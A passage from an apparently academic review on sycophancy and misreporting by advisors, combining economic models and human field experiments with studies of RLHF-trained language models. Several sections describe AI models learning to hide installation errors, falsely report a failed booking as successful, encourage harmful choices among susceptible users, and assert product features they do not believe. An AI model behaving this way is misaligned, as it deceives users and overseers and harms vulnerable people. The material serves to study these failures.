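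Independent raters would not help with misconceptions that most people share, and neither would the usual quality check of seeing whether raters agree with each other. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about biases that come from raters' shared working conditions, and it applies equally to shared beliefs.

Raters' preferences also can't explain the initial 30 per cent rate of agreement, because optimisation only reweights answers that the base model already gives. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests a cause unrelated to approval. Language models also revise their answers towards claims that the prompt attributes to sources other than the user. When the user and an outside source supported different wrong answers, the models chose the outside source's answer more often. Some apparent sycophancy may therefore be a general tendency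 to give too much weight to whatever the prompt contains.

### Raters who see only part of what the model did

A rater may not know whether a model's answer is true. When the model also carries out a task, she may not know what it did either. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training in which the rater sees only part of the model's behaviour and fills in the rest from her own beliefs. Such training rewards the model for how good its work looks to her.

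In their main example, a model installs a driver and then a package called CUDA, and the rater reads the log. Installing the driver is worth 1. If CUDA then installs correctly, the total is 11, and if it fails, the total is −4. The model can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one, say −9 in total, but it leaves the same log as stopping after the driver.

Suppose CUDA installs correctly half the time. The table shows what each course of action is worth on average and what it appears to be worth. The rater's suspicion is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

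| What the model does | True value | Apparent value, suspicion 20% | Apparent value, suspicion 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 1 | 5 | 2 |

If the rater is trusting, training on her approval teaches the model to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation* because the model gains approval by making the rater overestimate its work. With these numbers, hiding errors no longer benefits the model once her suspicion exceeds 50 per cent.

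Suspicion also has a drawback. If CUDA installs correctly only a fifth of the time, the model should stop after installing the driver, because stopping there is worth 1 and attempting CUDA is worth −1 on average. But a rater with a suspicion of 80 per cent would see the short log as a probable cover-up, so training favours attempting CUDA openly, even though the attempt will usually fail. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, which means doing worse work to make a better impression. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that he did last week's work.

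They prove that, if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, at least one of these faults must appear whenever training fails to produce the best behaviour. The trained model then looks at least as good as the best possible model but is actually worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger than the best model's. This difference equals the rater's average overestimate minus her average underestimate, so the overestimate must be larger (deceptive inflation), the underestimate smaller (overjustification), or both. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

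Developers could try to allow for what the rater can't see. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the training procedure exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs. It then found the best behaviour in three cases where ordinary training had not, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the model was suppressing errors. Developers can therefore infer from the rater's choices only the average value she places on successful installations with and without suppression, and more data from her would not separate the two values.

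Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop a less demanding version where developers model the rater's beliefs about a few important features of the behaviour. They describe an early experiment in which raters approved of a robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. A developer who knew that the raters believed the hand was grasping the ball could treat their approval as approval of grasping, and train the robot to do that. The proposal is theoretical, and the difficult part in practice would be finding out what raters believe.

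Even raters who see everything may approve of advice because they mispredict how acting on it will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem. Approval and accuracy can diverge even when the training target is perfect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained purely for correctness gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because the training did not reward convincing explanations.

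### Trained and strategic advisors

Training can lead a model to the same report as an advisor who consciously weighs approval against accuracy. In the investment example, suppose the base model's reports vary around its own estimate of 6 with a variance of 1. The rater believes the return will be 10, and the reward falls by half the squared distance between the report and 10. After optimisation, the average report is

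(6 + 10η)/(1 + η),

which is 8 at η = 1 and 9 at η = 3. The model behaves on average like an advisor with an approval weight of η/(1 + η). The weight here reflects how hard the developers optimised and doesn't require the model to want approval. It would be smaller if the base model's reports varied less, since optimisation would have fewer reports near 10 to promote.

In the game-theoretic models, a sophisticated decision-maker knows the advisor's strategy and interprets his reports accordingly, and the advisor anticipates this when choosing his strategy. The rater in Lang and colleagues' model instead has fixed beliefs about what a short log means, and training produces whatever behaviour exploits those beliefs. She resembles the credulous investors in Kartik and colleagues' model.

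Lang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the model behaves. If she knew that it always hid errors, she would be certain that a log without CUDA meant failure. She would then value hiding errors at its true worth, (11 − 9)/2 = 1, and training would favour logging them. They consider this assumption unrealistic. Raters might come closer to it over several rounds of training if they learned from earlier models' behaviour. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies a setting closer to game theory, in which the human and the assistant both choose strategies and each sees only part of the situation.

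Users could benefit from an advisor that doesn't anticipate their reaction. Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert changes his report as soon as the decision-maker learns to decode it. A trained model keeps the same policy until the next update, so a user who learns how much it biases its estimates can correct for the bias without causing more of it. This advantage may not last if her ratings go into the next round of training.

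Some models may also form expectations about their evaluators. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses how an agent with an oversimplified picture of what raters reward can settle on agreement as the way to earn approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions of a model that believed its grader rewarded honesty with versions that believed the grader rewarded completing the task. This belief made little difference to how often the model falsified reports or broke promises early in reinforcement learning, but it made a large difference later in training. A model like this could change what it reports as soon as it formed a new belief about its evaluator, without any further training.

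## Experiments and field studies with human advisors

An economist who forecasts growth of 3 per cent may expect 3 per cent, or may expect 1 per cent and prefer not to stand out. Others can't easily tell which, because they don't know what information he had. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving the advisor his information themselves, so that they know what an honest report would be.

### Reputation in the laboratory

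Meloso and colleagues used coloured balls to test a reputational model in which an advisor doesn't know how good his information is and the evaluator always learns the truth. Each ball had an outer shell and a hidden core, either of which could be blue or orange. The core's colour represented the state. The advisor saw the shell and reported its colour. Half the time the ball came from an informative urn, where shell and core always matched, and half the time from an urn where the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. The evaluator heard the report, saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The advisor earned one euro multiplied by that estimate, and the evaluator earned more the more accurate the estimate was.

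Ninety-four people took part at Bocconi University in Milan, and each kept the same role for 64 rounds. Blue cores made up 60 per cent of all cores in half the rounds and 80 per cent in the other half. Advisors had to report blue shells truthfully, so they could lie only by saying "blue" after seeing an orange shell, which moved the report towards the prior.

If the evaluator believes every report, the advisor gets a reputation of 67 per cent when his report matches the core and zero when it doesn't. An advisor who has seen an orange shell should therefore base his report on how likely the core is to be orange.

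| Share of blue cores | Chance the core is orange, given an orange shell | Expected reputation if he says "orange" | Expected reputation if he says "blue" | Advisors who chose the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 44% | 22% | 49% |
| 80% | 43% | 29% | 38% | 37% |

The advisor does better by lying under the stronger prior, whatever the evaluator believes. Under the weaker prior, honesty and lying are both equilibria. Lying is one because an evaluator who expects lies gives little credit for a correct "blue" and little blame for a wrong one.

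The last column covers the later rounds, when participants had some practice. Advisors were more truthful when the state was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. But under the strong prior they told the truth 37 per cent of the time, although doing so lowered their reputation by about ten percentage points on average. Under the weak prior about half of them lied, although honesty had a very slightly higher payoff. About 41 per cent of advisors usually lied under both priors, and 15 per cent usually lied under the strong prior but told the truth under the weak one. Both patterns fit an equilibrium of the model. Another 30 per cent usually told the truth under both priors, which doesn't fit the model, because lying is the only equilibrium under the strong prior.

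Meloso and colleagues suggest that the consistently truthful group disliked lying. They also ran sessions in which 47 other people reported to a computer that took every report at face value. Truth-telling rose to about 66 per cent under the weak prior, where honesty now clearly earned more, and stayed at about a third under the strong one. Concern for the evaluator can't explain the truth-telling under the strong prior, since the evaluator wasn't human. A dislike of stating falsehoods could explain it, as could a failure to notice that lying earned more.

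When the computer instead started with no assumption about advisors' honesty and learned from their reports, 48 further participants behaved just as participants did with human evaluators. Their early reports mixed truth and lies, so the computer never rated them as very honest, and the reward for honesty stayed small.

The human evaluators sensibly gave their highest ratings to a correct "orange", which nobody could fake, and their lowest to an incorrect one, but they were worse at judging "blue". Under the strong prior, an evaluator who knew how often advisors lied would have given an incorrect "blue" a rating of 44 per cent, since the advisor might well have seen orange. The average rating was 30. From ratings like these, Meloso and colleagues estimate that the median evaluator thought advisors were truthful 65 per cent of the time under the strong prior and 50 per cent under the weak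 one. The true figures were 37 and 49, so evaluators trusted advisors more under the strong prior even though advisors were less truthful there.

The likely explanation is that they mistook accuracy for honesty. When 80 per cent of cores are blue, an advisor who sees orange and says "blue" is right 57 per cent of the time, and when he is right he looks honest and well informed. In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Ottaviani advises firms to trust experts more when the outcome is more uncertain. The comparison supports him, though about half of these advisors lied even when the outcome was more uncertain.

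### Forecasters in the field

Researchers who study real forecasters can't see their signals, but they can compare many forecasts with what happened. Forecasts vary less than outcomes, and most forecasters miss the extremes in booms and recessions. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that honest forecasters do this too, because they rightly give weight to the prior, so the pattern doesn't by itself show herding, as the popular press often assumes it does. In the running example, where the decision-maker expects 10 per cent, honest forecasts would average 6 per cent if the true return were 2 per cent.

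A better test is whether forecasts far from the prior tend to be too far from it or not far enough. When an honest forecaster predicts 6, returns average 6. If the forecaster shades towards the prior, returns average further from the prior than the forecast, and if he exaggerates, they average closer to it. Ottaviani and Sørensen, whose model of forecasting contests predicts exaggeration, cite a study by Eric Zitzewitz that found it. Forecasters who overrated their own information would produce the same pattern, so the test can't show that they exaggerated on purpose. The finding is still evidence against the idea that professional advisors always drift towards what people already believe.

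### Workers who adopt the manager's opinion

The firm in Prendergast's model rewards agreement because it has nothing better to measure. Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, studied agreement that had no bearing on the work. In their experiment, 500 students in Lyon rated, from 1 to 100, a painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and the regularisation of illegal immigrants. The students then played in groups of one manager and three workers, and each worker answered two quiz questions. The manager, whose own wage was fixed, could look at the workers' scores and at their opinions on one of the topics before giving 10 points to one worker and 5 to each of the others.

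In the main treatment, workers learned the manager's opinion and could revise their own before she saw it. In a comparison treatment they could also revise, but a random draw decided who got the 10 points. The table covers workers who initially disagreed with the manager.

| | Manager awards the prize | Random draw awards the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the manager | 57% | 32% |
| Did not move | 37% | 60% |
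| Moved away | 6% | 8% |
| Average share of the gap closed, leaving out those who moved away | 42% | 19% |

Robin and colleagues conclude that most of the conformity was strategic. This is barely true if conformity is measured by the share of the gap closed, where the prize accounts for 23 of the 42 points, and false if it is measured by the number of workers who moved, where the prize accounts for 25 of the 57. The others would apparently have moved without the prize, perhaps because they like to agree or weren't sure what they thought of the painting.

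The approval weight w is the share of the gap an advisor closes, so an advisor with a weight of 0.42 moves 42 per cent of the way from his own view to the evaluator's. With squared penalties, the approval-weight model implies that everyone who cares about approval moves at least a little. But here more than a third of workers didn't move, 11 per cent matched the manager exactly, and those who moved closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap. This variation makes it hard for the manager to infer a worker's true view from his report, even if she knows the average weight. If her rating is 50 and he reports 59, he may think 59, or he may think 80 and have moved most of the way.

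Workers moved less toward their manager's opinion when they had said that their own opinion mattered to them. They conformed more on immigration than on music, but only if they were more conservative than their manager. Workers with low quiz scores closed slightly more of the gap between their opinion and their manager's, perhaps to make up for their scores.

Managers rewarded agreement, but less than half as much when they knew that workers could revise their opinions, which made agreement suspect. When workers couldn't revise, having the opinion closest to the manager's raised a worker's chance of the prize by 22 percentage points, and having the best score raised it by 32. When managers knew that workers could revise, the increases were 10 and 35 points. Of the 71 managers Robin and colleagues could classify, 21 responded only to the best score, 24 to both score and opinion, 11 only to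 opinion and 15 to neither.

A ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of earning five more points is worth half a point on average. In another treatment, changing an opinion cost a worker a full point, and the share who kept their opinions unchanged rose from 37 to 64 per cent. More than a third still changed theirs. Many of them probably overestimated what agreement would earn, although managers also seem to have penalised differences of opinion more heavily in this treatment.

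Another treatment tied the manager's pay to her workers' total score. She then gave more weight to scores when she awarded the prize, but the workers conformed as much as before. The bonus gave her no financial reason to change how she chose, because the quiz was already over and the groups changed every round. It may have drawn her attention to performance. Making the scores more reliable had little effect on managers, which fits poorly with the theory that favouritism comes from poor measures of performance. This result is less certain than the others, because an earlier version of the work, by Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), reported that more reliable scores did increase the weight on performance.

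### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor's livelihood is a stronger incentive than a few points in a laboratory experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who sends the report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator is the decision-maker, but the plant evaluates the auditor and wants a report that shows pollution within the legal limits.

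In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a reformed audit and left the rest under the usual system. Late in the second year, soon after the auditors' visits, independent engineers measured pollution again at a sample of plants from each group.

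Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants in the narrow band between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where the engineers found only 19 per cent. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

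The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who only wanted to please the plant would have had no reason to hide that it was clean. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often did not take a full set of readings and wrote down a figure that would pass. Such an auditor had no estimate to distort, so the problem was lack of effort as well as misreporting. The regulator believed the audits were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality, much as a decision-maker ignores reports in a babbling equilibrium.

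The reform had four parts.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | Very little oversight | Engineers repeat a random 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings match the back-checks |

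Random assignment prevented plants from dismissing auditors for unfavorable reports, and central payment prevented them from tying auditors' fees to favorable ones. The back-checks gave the regulator readings to compare with the auditors' own. The accuracy scheme paid the top rate to the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 rupees to the next quarter and the lowest rate to the rest, which kept the average payment at 45,000 rupees.

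False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors under the usual system understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the reform reduced this by about 0.21 standard deviations. Some misreporting continued under the reform, with auditors placing 39 per cent of plants just under the limit for particles, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' readings.

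Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the reformed system than at the others. The same firms changed their reports according to who chose and paid them, so the reform can't have worked only by attracting more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system than at those under the usual one. Most of the fall was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, which face the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The estimate is partly due to extremely high readings at a few plants under the usual system, and it drops to 0.14 or 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme values. They give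 good reasons to think those readings were genuine, but the size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting.

The reform introduced all four parts together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. An auditor who faced back-checks but still needed the plant to rehire him would still have a reason to be lenient. A higher fee alone would also do little, because they estimate that taking the readings cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, while the reform raised his fee by about 21,000.

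Some evidence bears on the reform's separate parts, though it doesn't come from random assignment. Accuracy pay began only in the second year, when reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no such jump elsewhere. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. At plants under the usual system, reports were also more accurate after a recent back-check, perhaps because auditors realised that their reports might be checked.

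### Catering to beliefs and selling for commission

Financial advisers' clients hold different beliefs, unlike polluting plants, which always want the same answer. An adviser who recommends an expensive fund to a client who already likes it may be trying to agree with her or to earn a fee. To separate these motives, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained people to advisers, posing as clients with different portfolios. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that are profitable for advisers, such as chasing funds with high recent returns, while others ran against the advisers' interests.

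| Client's portfolio | An adviser who wants to agree | An adviser who wants fees | What advisers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chases recent returns | Supports it | Supports it | Encouraged it |
| Well diversified, with low fees | Supports it | Suggests funds with higher fees | Pushed actively managed funds with higher fees |

Only the second row lets us distinguish the motives, and in those cases the advisers went against the client. Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers failed to correct their clients' biases and often reinforced those that earned the advisers money. These advisers look more like Morris's salesman than like sycophants. Advisers may also suggest changes so that clients don't question the need for an adviser, but that wouldn't explain why the changes favoured higher fees.

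Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, report field experiments in which life-insurance agents in India overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products with high commissions. These products were strictly dominated, meaning that customers had an alternative that was better for them in every respect. Cafemutual's *Competition, commission disclosure improve quality of advice* (2013), a trade-press report on the research, puts the share of agents who gave suitable advice at 9 per cent. In the experiments, agents also catered to the beliefs of uninformed customers, even when those beliefs were wrong, which a fixed preference for one product wouldn't explain.

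An agent who cares only about money may still tell customers what they want to hear, because he earns his commission only if they buy. Suppose an unsuitable policy pays him 30 and a suitable one pays 10. A customer who favours the unsuitable policy will buy it 60 per cent of the time if he recommends it, and will buy the suitable one 30 per cent of the time if he recommends that instead. His expected commission is 18 from recommending the unsuitable policy and 3 from recommending the suitable one. A customer who favours the suitable policy will buy it 60 per cent of the time if he recommends it, but will buy the unsuitable one only 15 per cent of the time, so he expects 6 from recommending the suitable policy and 4.5 from recommending the unsuitable one. He therefore recommends the policy each customer already favours. The executive in Che and colleagues' model similarly recommends what the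 board will accept.

To separate the motives, a researcher would need to change the commission but not the customer's beliefs. If the unsuitable policy paid 50 instead of 30, an agent motivated by commission would expect 7.5 from recommending it to the second customer and would stop agreeing with her. An agent who simply wanted to please her would keep agreeing.

A change in regulation came close to this test. In the 2013 version of their work, Anagol and colleagues describe a rule that required agents to disclose their commission on one product. Agents responded by recommending other products that had high commissions and no disclosure requirement. An agent who only wanted to agree with his customers would have had no reason to switch, unless the disclosure changed what the customers wanted. Anagol and colleagues also found that agents seemed to focus on how much customers paid in premiums,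 which determines the commission, rather than how much cover they needed. So although these agents' advice followed their customers' beliefs, money explains more of it than a wish to agree does.

### What carries over to the models and to AI

The models' common premise, that advisors change their reports when their rewards change, is well supported. In Lyon and Gujarat, researchers varied the reward at random, and the reports changed in the expected direction. The evidence is much weaker for the assumption that everyone in the game reasons alike. Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium results depend on an evaluator who knows how advisors behave, but the evaluators in Milan expected the opposite of what advisors did. Models that mix different kinds of people, like Kartik and colleagues' market of credulous and sophisticated investors, describe these participants better. These studies leave several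 predictions untested, including Prendergast's claim that firms may give up incentive pay to keep reports honest and Morris's claim that good advisors lie to avoid looking biased.

These figures can't be used to predict how AI assistants will behave. The third of advisors who told the truth at their own expense probably disliked lying before they entered the laboratory. How readily a language model misreports depends on its training, which may also reward agreement. The auditors in Gujarat could read about the new pay scheme and change their reports at the next visit. An assistant already in use earns nothing from its answers, and developers usually have to retrain it to change its incentives. It also can't keep the money saved by skipping a measurement, as an auditor can.

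The arrangement that corrupted the audits let plants choose their auditors. Users choose their assistants in much the same way, and they can leave if they dislike the answers. But a plant that hired a lenient auditor was deceiving the regulator, whereas a user who picks an agreeable assistant mostly misleads herself. Like Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper readers, she may pick one even if she wants only the truth.

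The method of the financial audits transfers best to AI models. Researchers already ask models the same question while posing as believers and as doubters, and they can also vary whether the model's developer would profit from the answer. They can repeat the test thousands of times with nothing else changed, which a team of trained clients could not do with an insurance agent.

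## Training experiments: does rewarding approval cause misreporting?

When the reform in Gujarat changed what auditors earned for their reports, their reports changed. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by training one copy on people's approval and another on accuracy, but it is harder to know what an honest report from the model would be. In Milan, the experimenters knew which colour each advisor had seen. A language model draws on everything in its training data, so experimenters know its evidence only if the answer depends on facts they put in the prompt.

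Many early studies didn't vary the reward. Shapira and colleagues describe this evidence as mostly observational. It often can't show whether the reward, the optimisation method or a combination of the two made a model more sycophantic.

### What raters and reward models prefer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first examined which answers human raters reward, using 15,000 pairs of answers from human preference data that Anthropic had used to train its assistants. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these features to predict which answer the rater had preferred. It was right about 71 per cent of the time, roughly as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

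Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the chance that a rater would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. If agreement had an effect that large, raters would choose the agreeing answer 56 per cent of the time when the answers were otherwise equal, which is a reward gap of 0.24 in the Bradley-Terry formula. That gap would increase how often a model endorses a mistake from 30 to 35 per cent at an optimisation strength of 1, and to 59 per cent at a strength of 5.

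To test the preference more directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that organic farming doesn't use pesticides. For each one they prepared a sycophantic answer that argued for the user's view, a short correction, and a longer correction that explained the mistake. They scored the answers with the reward model for Claude 2, an assistant that Anthropic released in 2023. The sycophantic answer scored higher than the short correction 95 per cent of the time. The longer correction usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

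The 95 per cent figure exaggerates how much the reward model favours agreement, because it comes from comparing a persuasive argument with a bare statement that the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues also used a different reward model to help pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, and apparently didn't select the corrections this way. They wanted answers like those a very capable sycophant might give, so the results don't show how often a reward model would prefer an ordinary sycophantic answer.

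Crowd workers mostly preferred the longer corrections to the sycophantic answers, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. These workers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and they couldn't look anything up, so many of their errors probably came from not knowing the truth, the same difficulty Prendergast's supervisor faces.

### What optimisation changed

Sharma and colleagues then optimised answers with these rewards and measured the effect on three kinds of sycophancy: praising an argument more if the user says he likes it, changing the answer to a factual question to match the user's guess, and repeating a user's mistake, for example by discussing a poem as the work of the wrong poet.

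When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the second and third kinds of sycophancy decreased. But more sycophancy remained than when they added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the same reward model was scoring. Optimisation can therefore make a model less sycophantic even if the reward model scores sycophantic answers higher than it needs to.

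Biased praise was the only form of sycophancy that increased during reinforcement learning in both Claude 2 and an older 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant trained with a different reward model. Repeated mistakes also increased in Claude 2 but showed no clear trend in the older assistant, whose biased answers increased. Praise may have increased in both because the quality of an argument is harder to check than the author of a poem, so the user's opinion has more influence on the reward model's score.

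Repeated mistakes became rarer under best-of-N selection and more common under reinforcement learning, although the same reward model scored the answers in both tests. The tests used different starting models and prompts. The results fit Shapira and colleagues' theory that the effect of a reward depends on which answers the starting model already gives.

Claude 2 was also sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training had probably contributed, either the initial training on large amounts of text or *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 published versions of models from five families. These included base models, versions after supervised fine-tuning or training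 on preferences, and finished assistants. Base models rarely dropped their answers when the user objected, but every version with further training did.

Some of those versions had received only supervised fine-tuning, so a reward for approval can't be necessary for this behaviour. The example answers may have taught it, if their writers tended to give way politely. The comparison with base models is imperfect, however, because a base model hasn't learned to act as an assistant. It may stick to its answer only because it doesn't treat an objection as something to respond to.

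### Approval without accuracy

Testing whether training for approval misleads real evaluators requires comparing their judgements with the truth, as Wen and colleagues did in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write computer programs. They hired people to judge the answers each model gave to 250 questions before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

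The models barely became more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. The last column below covers questions the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
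| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Each reading question had two possible answers, so an evaluator who guessed would be wrong half the time. Evaluators were wrong more often than that when they judged answers from the model trained with the first reward model. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less for the models that Wen and colleagues trained purely for correctness. This comparison comes closest to changing only the reward.

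In the programming task, the reward was 1 for a program that passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote simple tests. The trained model learned to write programs that passed such tests but were hard to read. One of them passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 27 per cent of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent, and its clearer structure made its error easier to find.

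The reading results now look much weaker. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut the stories short. For 86 to 88 per cent of the questions, the part the model saw didn't contain enough information to answer them. The reward model saw none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, each model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

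They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training with the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only this version of the experiment and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators.

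Wen's team defended the design by arguing that many companies have to shorten their inputs and that real raters don't have time to check long articles. Their reply was published with Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (2026), the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong.

The reply is a reasonable description of some raters, but it changes what the reading experiment is about, because a model without access to the relevant part of a story has little or no estimate of its own to misreport. Such a model is like the auditors in Gujarat who skipped the readings and wrote down a figure that would pass. Training for approval made the model's guesses more convincing, even to people who had the story in front of them, but the experiment doesn't show that a well-informed model would learn to misreport its estimate.

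Chandna and colleagues' objections affect the programming experiment less, because only about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's input limit. But a limit on the length of its programs may have led the model to write dense code, which would explain some of the evaluators' difficulty even if training did not reward misleading them.

### Ratings from users

In these experiments the model didn't know who would judge its answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the ratings come from users, whose messages reveal something about them. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, which were also language models.

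In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. In another task, the assistant learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

Williams and colleagues then made only a small minority of users susceptible, meaning that they gave high ratings to responses that encouraged harmful choices. The other users rewarded good advice. Even when just 2 per cent were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful choices, while still advising everyone else properly. The model could therefore still give good advice, but had learned when that advice would earn a lower rating.

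Standard tests for sycophancy and offensive language showed no difference between this model and the original. Averages hide such behaviour because a model that treats 2 per cent of users badly every time and everyone else well has an overall rate of bad behaviour of only 2 per cent. The tests may not have triggered the behaviour at all, because their prompts probably lacked the cues that the model had learned to use. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the scores often hardly changed even after training in which every user was susceptible. The tests therefore also seem to have used the wrong kinds of questions.

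Hired raters usually reveal less about themselves, but not always. Williams and colleagues note that in the Anthropic preference data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, the raters had talked with the models themselves. A model could therefore learn from a rater's messages what that rater would like to hear.

The simulated users rewarded harmful answers because of how the researchers set them up. The experiment therefore shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how many real people would give them. Williams and colleagues found similar effects in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result doesn't depend on one model. They also cited Wen's human evaluators as support, but that support is now weaker, partly because of a critique that Carroll himself later helped write.

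### What a model believes and what it claims

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a shopping task in which the experimenters knew exactly what the model had read. The model's prompt described three products. The customer wanted a particular feature but could see only the products' prices. For the cheapest product, the prompt indicated that the feature was present, absent or unknown. The study compared the claims of two small models before and after RLHF. The table shows how often the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

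| What the prompt indicated | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so we can calculate how much a customer would learn from the model's answers. When the model said that the product had the feature, it was right 73 per cent of the time before RLHF but only 39 per cent afterwards, barely above the 33 per cent chance a customer could expect without asking. Bad news remained credible, as it does from Crawford and Sobel's biased advisor. When the model said that the product lacked the feature, it was right 75 per cent of the time before RLHF and 79 per cent afterwards. But it said this in only 11 per cent of cases after RLHF, down from 27 per cent.

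Perhaps training had simply confused the model about the products. To find out, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the feature and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, p. Another language model read what it had told the customer and recorded its claim, y, as 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". They combined the two in a *Bullshit Index*, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that disregards the truth:

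index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|.

Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation is 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, the correlation is zero and the index is 1.

After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), and the model made many more positive claims when its measured belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the main change was a loss of commitment to reporting the truth, rather than confusion about it.

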